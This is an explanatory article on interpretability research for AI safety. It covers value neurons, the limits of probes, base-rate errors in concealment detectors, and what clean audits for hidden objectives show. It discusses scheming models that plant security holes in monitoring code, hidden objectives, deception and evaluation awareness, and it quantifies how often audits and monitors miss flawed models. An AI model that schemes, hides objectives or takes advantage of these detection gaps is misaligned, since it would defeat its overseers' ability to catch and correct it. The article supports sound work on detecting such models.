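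The cause of a model's misbehaviour can also be unclear. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, it may have been scheming or merely confused. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discusses this case in a companion post to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* because the two explanations call for very different responses. The team wants investigators to gather evidence for and against each explanation of an incident instead of inferring a motive from the damage.

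### A "value" signal that isn't a moral value

The word "value" can also cause confusion, because in reinforcement learning it means the reward a system can expect from its current position. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of value inside language models. They defined it as the probability that a model will get the right answer if it continues from where it is. If a paragraph of reasoning raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the "surprise" is +0.3.

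A probe trained to predict the value from a layer's activations still worked after the inputs that mattered least to it were removed, leaving less than 1% of the layer's neurons. The remaining neurons were named value neurons, and the neurons that track surprises were named dopamine neurons, both by analogy with the brain.

To see whether a model uses the value neurons, they set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters before and after they did this in its second layer:

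| Test | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing value neurons in the fifth layer cut the MATH500 score to 1.2%, while removing random neurons barely affected it. Xu and colleagues still describe the causal evidence as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, and removing those could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to reward. Removing third-layer neurons chosen by two methods unrelated to reward also lowered the score, to 61.6% and 48.2%. The results on factual recall are evidence against general damage, but such damage could affect a long calculation more than a one-line answer because the calculation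 has more steps that can go wrong.

Even if later experiments confirm the result, these "value neurons" track whether the model is likely to succeed, which doesn't tell an engineer what the model cares about. The signal could be just as high while a model correctly works out how to make a poison, so it doesn't measure whether success would be good for anyone. It also doesn't show that the model is trying to succeed, because a system can use an estimate of its progress without that estimate being its goal.

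### What a feature's name covers

A feature named after the texts that activate it most strongly may also respond to many other texts. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to represent God in a very small network. On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model also got different results.

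Probes for a chosen concept have a similar weakness. A probe for cats depends on the contexts researchers used to build it, and the model may represent cats differently as pets, in biology and in metaphors. Astral Codex Ten suggests that ethical concepts are more likely to vary in this way. For example, a "harm" probe built from violent texts might miss a reply that talks somebody into a ruinous loan.

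Other kinds of readout are also easy to overinterpret. A feature that distinguishes highly rewarded reasoning may only detect a finished answer, and written descriptions of activations can include invented details. Nanda's experience suggests using different tools for different jobs. His team found sparse autoencoders quite good for generating explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than probes and other simple methods for detecting or changing a concept the researchers had already chosen.

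The flags from a correctly named probe can also become less reliable in new settings simply because the property is rarer there. Suppose a probe detects 95% of replies that conceal something and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test set where half the replies conceal something, 95% of the replies it flags do. If only one reply in a hundred conceals something in ordinary use, the same probe with the same error rates is right about only 16% of the replies it flags.

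### Finding nothing

A clean result can mean that the problem is absent, that it didn't occur in the sample, or that the tool can't detect it. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 300 conversations will contain no examples about 74% of the time, and even a perfect tool would then find nothing.

A clean result is even less informative when the tool is weak. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. (The 15% is the top of the range for agents that used a natural language autoencoder on the Haiku model.) One clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only 8.6%. Ten clean audits would lower it to 2.1% if each had an independent chance of finding the objective. But if all ten read the same wrong layer, the last nine add no information.

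Engineers should report which flaws an inspection could have found. They can plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and measure how often the tool detects it, as researchers did in the auditing experiments. If the tool then finds nothing in the original model, that is some evidence that the model has no similar flaws, but weaker evidence that it has no accidental ones.

### How much assurance researchers expect

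Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but "weak at being complete or precise". It recommends aiming for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators can show that a model deliberately misled a user if they have enough evidence about that one conversation, but showing that it will never do so would require ruling out deliberate deception in every conversation it might have.

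In his talk the day after the team published these views, Nanda said that interpretability is not "a silver bullet". He criticised the field's earlier focus on understanding a model so completely that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. The work on Sonnet 4.5 had not relied on such understanding, because a single subtraction had been enough. In his account of Anthropic's change of priorities in 2026, Jack Lindsey also favours work with nearer-term uses over complete understanding.

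These statements come from teams at two companies, and other researchers are more ambitious. If Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, researchers may eventually be able to make broader claims about what a network contains, although Nanda's objection about harmless neurons combining would still apply. Astral Codex Ten reports that the field is starting to feel exciting again after a discouraging period in 2024 and 2025.

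Nanda is also more hopeful than his remarks about complete understanding suggest. He points out that models have only recently become capable enough for researchers to study problems such as evaluation awareness directly. His team thinks that tools can be very useful without explaining everything, for example by catching misbehaviour with few resources or by showing what a safety technique changed. The team also counts a failure to elicit misbehaviour as a good sign, though not as proof.

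The team's best argument for optimism is that tools that inspect a model's internals can miss different flaws from those that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of flawed models and an internal tool misses 50%. If the failures are unrelated, both miss only 10% of flawed models, so even a mediocre tool halves the number that go undetected. If the internal tool misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20%. Developers can estimate which case is closer to the truth by planting flaws that behavioural tests are known to miss and checking how many the internal tool finds.
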